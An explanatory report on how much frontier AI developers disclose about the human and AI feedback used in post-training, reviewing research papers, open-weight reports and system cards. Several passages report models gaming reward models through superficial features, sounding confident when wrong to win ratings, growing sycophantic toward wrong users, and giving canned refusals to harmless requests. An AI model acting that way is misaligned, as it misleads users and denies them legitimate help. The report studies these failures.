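# What frontier AI developers disclose about the feedback used in post-training

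## What post-training feedback is and what a full account of it would state

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It can then continue a document fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is all the training that follows, and developers use it to make the model useful, safe and capable at chosen tasks. Much of it uses feedback, in which a person or an automated system evaluates the model's outputs and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The feedback source can be a contractor, an employee, a user, another AI model or an automatic check. The feedback mix is the share that each source contributes.

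The choice of judge matters because a model picks up whatever its judges reward, including habits that nobody intended. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of models that sound confident when they are wrong, which can lead people to rate them more highly.

### The stages in order

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts (whatever the user types) with good replies and train the model to reproduce the replies. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to failed training runs, says that this stage teaches form, while the later stages teach taste and judgement. People wrote most of the replies by hand in early pipelines, but AI models now write many of them. Training data generated by an AI model is called synthetic data, and training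 one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. An example answer is not itself a judgement of the model's output, although somebody or something usually decided which examples to keep.

In the next stage, developers collect preference data. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. Developers use comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), which Verma calls the canonical modern account, covers this stage at length. Some early projects asked raters to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers reduced the mark to a plain choice of one answer over the other before training on it. The chosen answer may be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other one.

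A few hundred thousand such choices cannot cover every answer a model might give, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual formula linking those numbers to the judges' choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, P is the probability that the judge prefers a, and r is the reward model's score for an answer. The sigmoid function σ, defined as σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers a. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing because only the difference counts, so a reward score on its own has no natural meaning.

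Training the reward model means adjusting r to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, the error is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example above, the error is about 0.31 if the judge picked a and about 1.31 if the judge picked b. The larger error changes the two scores more, in the direction of the judge's choice.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) explains that this penalty keeps the training stable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the preferences came from people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when they came from an AI model.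 Even in RLHF, people see the pairs used to train the reward model but do not see most of the answers it later scores.

Two variations do without a separate reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the first, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preferred and rejected answers without a reinforcement learning loop. In the second, a program replaces the learned judge. It runs the model's code against unit tests, or compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and the result is the reward. These verifiable rewards still tend to depend on people. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) counts them, along with RLHF, among the methods that rely on human annotation, because the program needs reference answers.

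### Who and what does the judging

Contractors do much of the paid comparison work. They usually come through data vendors, companies that recruit people to write, rate or check training data. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, about $500,000, under which the vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks and the developer expects to discard much of the early batches. Contractors can supply many comparisons and can judge qualities that an ordinary reader can see: clarity, tone and whether the reply addresses the question. They are weaker on hard material. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. They also point out that paying per example gives raters a reason to hurry.

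Experts can fix some of this, because a programmer or a mathematician can find faults that a general reader misses. But experts are scarce, and developers have to book work in those two fields weeks ahead. A developer's own staff are scarcer still. They know what the model is supposed to do, so they are well suited to deciding disputed cases and checking other people's labels. They can also have influence well beyond the labels they produce. For example, Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's published account of its 2022 pipeline describes choosing raters for their agreement with the researchers' judgements.

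Users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, or pick between two replies shown side by side. This is the only source that reflects real questions from the product's users. It is also noisy and open to sabotage, and users cannot tell how their feedback is used. According to Lambert, some applications train on users' choices between replies, while others use them only to compare models.

An AI judge works from written instructions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example for customer service that describes a good response as "courteous, clear, and concise" and asks the judge which of two replies it prefers. Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, uses a list of principles as the instructions. AI feedback is attractive because it is cheaper and faster than human feedback. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than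 $10, and an AI label less than one cent. Lambert also describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as low in noise but high in bias.

Judges may agree often because they judge well or because they share the same mistakes, and the rate of agreement alone isn't enough to tell which. *TaP* (2025) had people and AI models judge pairs of answers to 300 prompts. The people agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and the AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Agreement between people and AI judges varies a good deal with the task. Casper and colleagues collected three experiments in which the two disagreed up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time.

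When a task has a right answer, automatic checks are the cheapest form of feedback to repeat and the hardest to dispute. They can determine whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, but not whether the poem is good. For open-ended tasks, some developers now use rubrics, which break quality into separate criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an AI judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the results into one reward.

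These sources overlap more than their names suggest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes annotators who could consult search engines and AI assistants, and who had an AI model run code for them, as long as they made the final decision themselves. The team counts this as human annotation. Reward models improved by 3.2 points when annotators worked with the full set of tools and guidelines, compared with 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers. A statement that "humans" labelled the data could describe either procedure.

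### Six things a full account would state

Researchers have called for more disclosure since at least 2023. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers credited reward models with much of their success but published very little about them. Casper and colleagues (2023) listed what companies should tell the public or auditors, including how they selected and trained raters, how they chose examples, what form the feedback took and how they checked its quality. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly scoring of developers' openness, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask separately about human-generated, synthetic and usage data, and about the instructions that data workers receive.

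The 2023 list omits how many judgements there were and how much each kind counted. With those added, a full account of post-training feedback covers six questions.

1. Who or what judged? "Human feedback" could mean a vendor's contractors, doctors, employees or the public, with or without AI assistance. For an AI judge, the answer includes which model it was.
2. Under which instructions? Two groups of raters with different guidelines can reward opposite behaviour, for example on when to refuse. The same goes for an AI judge and its principles.
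3. On which prompts? Prompts fix the topics on which the model gets any feedback at all. Lambert reports that writing them is now one of the main uses of human effort, so people can shape a model whose answers only machines have judged.
4. How many judgements? The useful figure is the number that went into training. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on preference data that no final model used, so a purchase order overstates the case.
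5. With what weight in the reward? *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* names "what you reward and how much" as a central difficulty of the whole method. A developer may add several rewards together, or apply unit tests to coding prompts and a reward model to conversation. In the second arrangement the share of prompts does much of the work of a weight. Under DPO there is no explicit reward, and the nearest equivalent is how heavily each set of pairs counts in training.
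6. For which model version? Developers repeat the cycle, and preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. Meta collected its data for Llama 2, a 2023 model, in 14 stages. An accurate description of one release may be wrong for the next, even under the same product name.

### Why a mix needs a unit

A developer could truthfully publish very different percentages for the human and AI shares of its feedback, depending on how it measures them. Suppose people label 10,000 pairs of answers. The developer trains an AI judge on those labels, and the judge then labels another 990,000 pairs. AI produced 99% of the labels, but all of the feedback derives from human judgement, because the judge learned its preferences from the first 10,000 labels. At Lambert's prices, the human labels cost at least $10,000 and the AI labels less than $9,900, so human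 labels account for most of the spending. If half of the reward comes from unit tests and half from a reward model trained evenly on all million pairs, AI labels account for 49.5% of the reward and human labels for 0.5%.

Descent is the loosest of these measures. If the judge differs from people on one pair in ten, 99,000 of its labels are ones people would not have given. In a weak sense, all AI feedback descends from people, because AI judges learn from human-generated data and humans write their prompts, as Casper and colleagues observe. By that standard, every developer would have to report 100% human feedback.

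Real projects look much like the invented one. Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and kept 26 million. In the first of two stages, which covered about a million pairs, Liu and colleagues used human-verified labels to guide AI judges through eight rounds. The second, far larger stage used no human annotation. Human labels were therefore a small minority, yet when the team tested one round in isolation, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human curation raised it by 2.3. These scores come from tests of reward models rather than of a finished chatbot, but they suggest that a source's importance is not proportional to the number of labels it provides.

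Which examples people label seems to matter more than how many they label. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had an AI model label two well-known preference datasets, trained a reward model on those labels, and asked people to review only the pairs where the reward model's scores suggested a mistake. With 6–7% of the usual human effort, the labels became about as accurate as a fully human set. Outsiders can't produce this kind of breakdown of human and AI labels for the leading models. Lambert describes the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, and a model's outputs give only a rough idea of it.

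The right unit depends on who is asking. Safety researchers mostly need the weights and the identity of the judge, since an error that the judge shares with the model will go unnoticed in training. Workers need to know the number of judgements, the instructions and the pay; Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for distressing work. Users want to know whether their own ratings and conversations were used. A regulator needs figures that it can check and compare across companies, so the companies have to use the same unit. A hospital thinking of buying a model would want to know whether doctors judged the medical answers, and an overall percentage of human feedback would tell it little about that.

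## What developers' research papers and open-model reports have told

Much of what the public knows about the feedback behind ChatGPT and Claude comes from papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 and 2023. These papers give actual counts of people and judgements, but the counts apply to models that both companies have long since replaced. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have published more recent reports. These reports answer some of the six questions well and others hardly at all.

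### The early papers, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions and called it InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. In a screening test, the researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, and graded the candidate's replies to delicate prompts. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement and a grade of 6 out of 7, but made the final choice subjectively.

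The contractors who passed the screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without the test, to see whether the model pleased people who had not helped train it. That group agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not seem to have made the contractors more consistent, although the two groups may have labelled different material. The team also trained reward models on four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for the contractors used in training, and the small drop suggests that the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular raters. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the preferences of their contractors and researchers, and they do not claim that it follows human values in general.

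The example answers covered 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 of which contractors had written. For the reward model, contractors ranked answers to 33,207 prompts, of which customers had written 26,584. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels. The reward model's training data contained many more comparisons than prompts, because a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

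OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. The instructions excerpted in the paper's appendix are the ones for the final tests, so anyone who reads them as the training instructions will get the priorities backwards.

Anthropic published a rare set of figures on mixing human and AI judges. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model they had trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, which would therefore also help with harmful requests. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised its own answer against a written principle and then rewrote it, repeating this four times for each prompt with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16 each time. The team then fine-tuned a fresh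 model on the rewritten answers.

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and the researchers asked a separate model, in a multiple-choice question, which was less harmful. They used the probabilities it assigned to options A and B as the label, so a 70–30 split towards A gave a softer label than a 100–0 split. They then trained a single reward model on these labels and human comparisons for helpfulness.

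People supplied 135,296 of the comparisons and AI supplied 182,831, so the human share was 42.5%. People also wrote all the helpfulness prompts and 42,496 of the harmful ones, or 56% of the prompts behind the comparisons. For reinforcement learning, the team added another 965,442 model-written prompts, which lowered the human-written share to about 14%.

Bai and colleagues also explain how a small change in workers' instructions can alter a model. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked workers to choose the more harmless of two answers. Refusing to discuss a subject is completely harmless, so workers probably chose refusals often, and the model learned to give canned ones. For the tests in the 2022 paper, the team told workers to prefer an answer that engaged with the request and explained its objection.

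Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is a different kind of document, because it describes a model that Meta released. Contractors wrote a prompt, compared answers from two versions of the model, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in this way and added about 1.5 million from public datasets. (The rows of its table add up to 1,577 more than the printed total, a slip too small to matter.)

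Meta put the four grades to use instead of reducing them to a plain choice. It subtracted a margin m, larger for stronger preferences, inside the usual error formula:

error = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In the earlier example, the chosen answer scores 2 and the other scores 1. Adding a margin of 1 raises the error from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

Meta also gave some of its mixing proportions. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and it trained the safety model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. It left out every pair in which a contractor had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would generally prefer the safer answer. The safety data therefore reflect Meta's judgement as well as the contractors', though the rule may well be sensible.

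Meta collected only 27,540 example answers, none of which contained Meta user data. It stopped there after finding that the model's own answers were often as good as those contractors wrote, and shifted its effort to comparisons. It also found that data from different vendors led to markedly different models, which is a good reason for a full account to name the vendors.

Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it ran six rounds of training, with new human comparisons in each. Some comparisons included a third answer, an edited version ranked above the other two. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found no information in Meta's work after Llama 2 about how it used its preference data. That seems too harsh, since the Llama 3 paper includes statistics on the comparisons used in training. But Meta describes the annotation process as similar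 to Llama 2's, so readers need the Llama 2 paper to follow the Llama 3 one.

OpenAI had stopped giving this kind of detail four months before Llama 2 came out. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI used RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

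A later part of the same report does describe one feedback source in detail. OpenAI found that its instructions to contractors had sometimes been too vague, and that the model could become too willing to help with crimes or too cautious about innocent requests. So it used GPT-4 itself as an additional judge. Given an answer and a human-written rubric, GPT-4 classified the answer as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as a rambling one), disallowed content, or a safe reply. OpenAI then rewarded refusals of harmful prompts and replies to harmless ones. It mentions calculating the best weights for these judges but does not give the values. GPT-4's "RLHF" therefore included AI feedback as early as 2023, though the one-sentence summary near the start of the report does not indicate this.

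### The gap between a method paper and a product

A method paper is evidence that a laboratory made a technique work on particular models at a particular date. Showing that the laboratory used the technique in a product takes separate evidence. People often use the InstructGPT paper to explain ChatGPT, a close relative that OpenAI released later in 2022. But *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI reported adding conversations in which people had played both the user and the assistant, which it combined with the InstructGPT data in dialogue form. The InstructGPT paper's dataset counts therefore do not apply to ChatGPT, although the method carried over.

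Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI reports using the method on research models of up to 52 billion parameters, the year before the company first released Claude. The paper does not establish the common claim that Anthropic trains Claude with the method.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) describes training that still relied on human feedback. People made more than two-fifths of the comparisons, and the model that wrote the first answers had itself learned from human judgements. Bai and colleagues chose the 16 principles in the appendix in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research and thought that a larger group of stakeholders should rewrite them, which is a reason to doubt that Claude follows those principles. AI judges supplied 57.5% of the comparisons in the 2022 paper, but that figure can't establish their share of today's preference data.

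It is a fair guess that Anthropic still uses something descended from Constitutional AI, its 2022 method for training models with AI feedback on written principles, since the method had worked well and cost less than human labelling. Confirming this would require a dated statement in which Anthropic names a model and specifies which parts of the method it used. Anthropic's statement that it published Constitutional AI in 2022 is first-hand evidence about its research, but not about how it trained a particular product.

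### What open-weight reports publish now

The technical report for an open-weight model avoids much of this problem because it describes a named model that anyone can download and test. Readers still have to rely on the developer's account of how the model was made, unless the training data and code are also public.

The reports differ most clearly on who or what judged the models' answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes using rules and test cases wherever an answer is easy to check. For everything else, DeepSeek has replaced the conventional reward model, which returns only a number, with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it. DeepSeek gives it rubrics to guide the scoring. The model being trained judges its own answers, and DeepSeek trains it to write and evaluate at the same time.

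DeepSeek writes that this approach needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but does not say how many. It is more specific elsewhere in the report, where it gives the peak learning rate for each of the two models and the 33 trillion tokens (pieces of text) on which it trained the larger one. DeepSeek also calls the resulting scores highly robust, but gives no comparison with human judges alongside that claim. Such a comparison would be useful because the model being trained is also the judge.

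*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, describes combining three types of reward for general conversation and writing: fixed rules, learned reward models that score the finished answer, and generative reward models. The learned reward models give steady signals, but the model in training can learn to exploit superficial features that they score highly. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Zhipu also uses answers written by human experts, because it found that training only on model-written text leads to verbose and formulaic prose. A count of preference labels would not include these answers, which serve as examples of style.

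Both developers finish with a form of feedback that fits poorly into the usual division between human and AI preferences. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for different fields and then has the final model learn from them. Zhipu uses earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers, to restore skills that later training had weakened. The model writes an answer, and for each token Zhipu computes

signal = log(teacher's probability ÷ model's probability)

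If the teacher gives a token a 40% chance and the model gives it 20%, the signal is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives the token a lower chance than the model does, the signal is negative. Every token gets a score this way, but nobody compares two answers or checks a result at this stage. Whatever the teacher learned from people, rules or other models reaches the final model indirectly.

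*GLM-5* is more specific about some quantities than others. Zhipu reports more than 10,000 software tasks with automatic checks, and says that it kept its reasoning data "roughly balanced" across four domains. For the final stage, it says that it mixed prompts from the teachers' training sets "in appropriate proportions", without specifying them.

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, names more of the datasets and models it uses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, then RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the RLHF data and lists its contents: a preference dataset called HelpSteer3, a subset of people's votes from the chatbot comparison site Arena, and a synthetic set of safety examples. The judge is a version of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained further under the HelpSteer3 framework. It compares every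 pair of answers that the model being trained generates for a prompt. NVIDIA calls this RLHF, although only part of the data comes from people.

NVIDIA's reports also show how quickly a description can go out of date. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a paper on the whole model family, NVIDIA said it trained on all its tasks simultaneously, including software engineering, because this was more stable than training in stages. Four months later, in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it reported training on end-to-end software engineering in a separate stage, because those tasks ran so much more slowly that they held up the others.

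### Open weights and open feedback data

A developer can release a model's weights while keeping all of its preference labels private. Outsiders can use the weights to study how the model behaves, but they need the feedback data to find out which judgements made it behave that way. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, releases both the weights and the feedback data for its Olmo models, along with intermediate versions of the models from each stage of training.

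In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 describes an unusual source of preference data. Its researchers found that training their model further on the reasoning of Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, made it worse. Training it to prefer Qwen3 32B's answers over those of a much weaker model improved it. They always labeled the stronger model's answer as the better one, without having a person or model compare the two.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference data for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 included 125,000 of these contrast pairs and another 125,000 for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. The study also used the open data to trace sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user who is wrong. This behavior more than doubled after the preference stage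 and persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. When the researchers trained on each kind of pair separately, the contrast pairs produced more sycophancy than the GPT-judged ones.

This result bears on a 2022 argument by Bai and colleagues that publishing tens of thousands of preference labels would reveal little about a model's training objectives, because no one could take in so many at once. They thought a short list of principles would be far more informative. But a list of principles would not have exposed this fault, because no principle prescribed it. Few people would learn much by reading 250,000 pairs, as Bai and colleagues said, but the researchers found the fault by retraining the model on parts of the data, which they could do only because the data were public.

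Such experiments are cheap enough for a university group. *GAW-PO* (2026), a study of training algorithms by a different team, used only the short, single-turn English examples from the Olmo 3 preference set, about 209,000 pairs, or 80% of the original. One full training run took the equivalent of about 40 hours on a single graphics processor.

When a developer releases a model's weights but not its feedback data, researchers can still run a weaker kind of test. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that most published recipes mix many datasets, so readers learn what the mixture achieved but not what each part contributed. The researchers trained NVIDIA's finished model further on five datasets from the vendor Surge AI, one at a time. The software dataset raised its score on a coding test from 86.9% to 92.1%. With the tool-use dataset, the share of office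 tasks in which the model never opened the inbox or the messaging app fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. These figures measure what each dataset adds to a finished model, not how much any part of NVIDIA's own mixture had contributed.

Instructions for an AI judge are easier to publish than those for a team of contractors, because they must all be written down. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research effort, trained its Apertus model on controversial topics by having Qwen3-32B score answers against the 11 articles of the published Swiss AI Charter. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the judge's prompt contains the full charter, and describes a survey that asked people whether chatbots should follow each article. To check the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse and tested whether the scores tracked the decline. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the same model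 damaged and graded the answers, so it might miss kinds of harm that it would never introduce.

Three of these projects use Qwen models. Apertus and NVIDIA's RLHF use them as the judge, and Olmo 3 uses them to generate both the better and the worse answers in its contrast pairs. The models' preferences come from Alibaba's own post-training. Alibaba releases weights but is otherwise among the less open developers, scoring 26 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The other half of Olmo 3's pairs depends on GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI has not released. Ai2 can publish every label it used, but not the feedback that shaped the preferences of Qwen and GPT-4.1.

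Developers disclose least about the people involved. Ouyang and colleagues describe a screening test, an onboarding process and a shared chat room where contractors could ask questions, but leave out what OpenAI paid them. Zhipu says it wrote science questions with unnamed "annotation vendors". It also credits "expert human responses" with making GLM-5's prose more natural, but its account of the method does not include the experts' fields, how many there were, or what Zhipu asked them to write.

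## What system cards and model cards say about today's leading models

Developers publish system cards and model cards alongside particular models, so any statement about feedback in a card is first-hand evidence about a named model. This avoids the main weakness of the early research papers, which describe a method without showing that any product used it. But the cards contain few such statements, and most would be true of almost any feedback mix.

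### OpenAI's sentence about users and trainers

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists three kinds of training data: public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), with only the model names changed.

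OpenAI's statement about information from users, trainers and researchers covers all of the training data, including pretraining text, though it resembles a description of RLHF. A contractor who compares two answers provides information, and so does an employee who writes a chemistry tutorial or a user who pastes in a contract. The statement would still be true if OpenAI had trained on users' conversations and ignored every thumbs up. It establishes only that users, trainers or researchers contributed something to each of these models.

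OpenAI's list begins with the word "including", so an item's absence doesn't show that OpenAI didn't use it. The list doesn't mention AI judges or synthetic data, for example, but OpenAI may have used plenty of both.

In the next paragraph of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains that it uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. It doesn't specify here whether a unit test, a mathematician, another AI model or something else identifies those mistakes during training. OpenAI adds that reasoning helps the models follow its guidelines and policies, but it does not say whether anyone used those policies to score answers.

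OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published eight weeks later, omits the sentence about users and trainers. Its training section describes the data in 23 words instead of 96, stating only that OpenAI trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The paragraph on reinforcement learning is unchanged.

The deletion shows that OpenAI changed its documentation, but it is not evidence that OpenAI stopped using people's data in training. In the shorter sentence, OpenAI still likens Astra to its other models, and it lists both synthetic data and human-generated text in the summary of training content it published under EU law.

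The omission is also easy to miss. The Astra card's change log covers edits made to that card after publication, so it doesn't show sentences dropped between two models. Readers can find those only by comparing the two cards. OpenAI does at least keep the passage under a fixed heading, "Model Data and Training", which it used again in November in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

### Google's list, and the word "critic"

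Google is more specific than OpenAI because it separates post-training from the earlier stage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists instruction-tuning data (the prompts and good replies used in supervised fine-tuning), reinforcement-learning data and human-preference data among the post-training data. This shows that human preferences helped shape Gemini 3 Pro after its initial training. OpenAI's sentence leaves unclear whether the same is true of GPT-5.6.

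"Reinforcement-learning data" is the vaguest of the three. Google says its reinforcement learning techniques "can leverage" data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Those subjects suit automatic checks, since a program can verify a formal proof. It is reasonable to guess that Google used such checks, but the wording only describes what data the techniques can use, and the reward could also have come from a model that graded the reasoning.

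Google then gives a second list, by origin, which includes public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed data, user data, synthetic data, and data that Google acquires or generates in its business or gets directly from its workforce. The user data include interactions with the model, subject to Google's terms and users' settings. Google doesn't connect this list to the first, so the human preferences could have come from users choosing between two replies, from employees, or from a vendor's contractors, whose work would presumably count as acquired data.

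Five pages later, among the measures for reducing risk, Google lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". It doesn't define "critic". In reinforcement learning, the word often means a component that estimates how well the model will do. It could also mean a language model that reviews answers, which would make this RLAIF. Or Google might mean a reward model trained on human comparisons, in which case the phrase describes ordinary RLHF. Because the phrase appears in a list of safety measures, it may apply only to safety training, not to coding, for example.

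Even a clearer phrase, such as "human and AI feedback", would not settle much. If h is the human share of the feedback in some stated unit, the phrase means only that

0 < h < 1

One developer could have contractors compare 900,000 pairs of answers and an AI judge compare another 100,000. A second could have an AI judge compare a million pairs and its staff compare a hundred. People would supply 90% of the labels in the first case and about 0.01% in the second, yet both developers could truthfully say they used "human and AI feedback." From that phrase, a reader can conclude only that both people and an AI judge took part. The reader can't tell whether the AI judge learned its preferences from people, or whether people and the AI judged answers on the same subjects.

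A developer could make its card much more informative by adding one sentence, such as "Contractors made 40% of the comparisons for general conversation, and automatic checks supplied the whole reward for code." Readers would then know who or what judged the responses, on which prompts, and part of how the feedback was weighted.

The table shows how well the OpenAI and Google cards answer the six questions that a full account would answer. It covers their sections on training data and their descriptions of training for safety and alignment. "Partly stated" means the developer mentions something relevant but too vaguely to answer the question, and "absent" means those passages leave it unanswered.

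| Question | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what judged? | Partly stated: users, trainers and researchers supplied data, but perhaps not judgements | Absent | Partly stated: human preferences and an undefined "critic" |
| Under which instructions? | Partly stated: unspecified guidelines and policies | Partly stated: the Model Spec, as something the model learns | Partly stated: a list of safety policies |
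| On which prompts? | Partly stated: a few trained skills, such as not overwriting users' files | Partly stated: several topics, and attacks written by AI | Partly stated: reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving |
| How many judgements? | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| With what weight in the reward? | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| For which model version? | Partly stated: one description for three models | Partly stated: names Astra, but much of the text is common to other models | Stated: Gemini 3 Pro, which is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model |

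The two rows for numbers are empty for every model. The Gemini card is the oldest of the three, from November 2025, so the fuller entries in its column don't show how Google trained later models.

### Anthropic's cards and text that stays the same

Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as a "proprietary mix" that includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. By mentioning synthetic data, Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI does in the training sections for GPT-5.6 and Astra. The term "private datasets" is much less specific, since it could cover a licensed newspaper archive or a million comparisons by contractors.

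Anthropic's cards for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to a limited set of partners, also have a section on crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through online platforms. In both cards, this section follows the one on training data. Google's card has no such section, and OpenAI's training sections mention at most "human trainers".

Outside readers disagree about how much such general passages count as disclosure. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Fable 5's training data and methods as "undisclosed", although the card has a section on them. That label is fair for an engineer who wants to reproduce the model, but too harsh for someone who only wants to know whether Anthropic used synthetic data.

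The text changes little from one Claude model to the next. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews each major system card, found no meaningful differences between the training section for the 5.2 models and earlier ones. This account is second-hand, and Mowshowitz was looking for news, so he might not have reported a small deletion like OpenAI's. But the finding is plausible, because a summary this general can stay accurate even when the feedback changes a lot. For the same reason, identical wording doesn't show that the developer trained two models the same way.

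Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI about which model a description covers. Anthropic explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the same feedback shaped both, and that Fable 5 has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI uses a single description for GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in capability and cost. Readers can't tell whether the two smaller models had the same feedback as Sol or learned partly from Sol's answers.

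Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a broad range of biology questions trigger a switch from Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone who asks Fable 5 about a virus may therefore be reading an answer from a model with a different feedback history, which the training section for Fable 5 does not cover.

### What behaviour documents add

OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution are behaviour documents, in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. They are useful evidence of what the developer is training the model to do. If a model refuses a request that its behaviour document says it should answer, a reader can reasonably call that a failure of training rather than a choice by the developer.

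Documents such as Claude's constitution are much weaker evidence about feedback, because a developer can use the same text in several ways. It can give the text to contractors as guidelines, put it in an AI judge's prompt (as the Apertus team did with the Swiss AI Charter), have a model write example answers that follow it, or train on the document itself. It can also keep the text out of training and only test the finished model against it. So if Anthropic said it had post-trained a model towards the values in Claude's constitution, readers would know the goal but not who judged the answers, how often, or how much each judgement counted. They would not even know whether Anthropic had used RLAIF, although the company's 2022 method did have an AI judge work from written principles.

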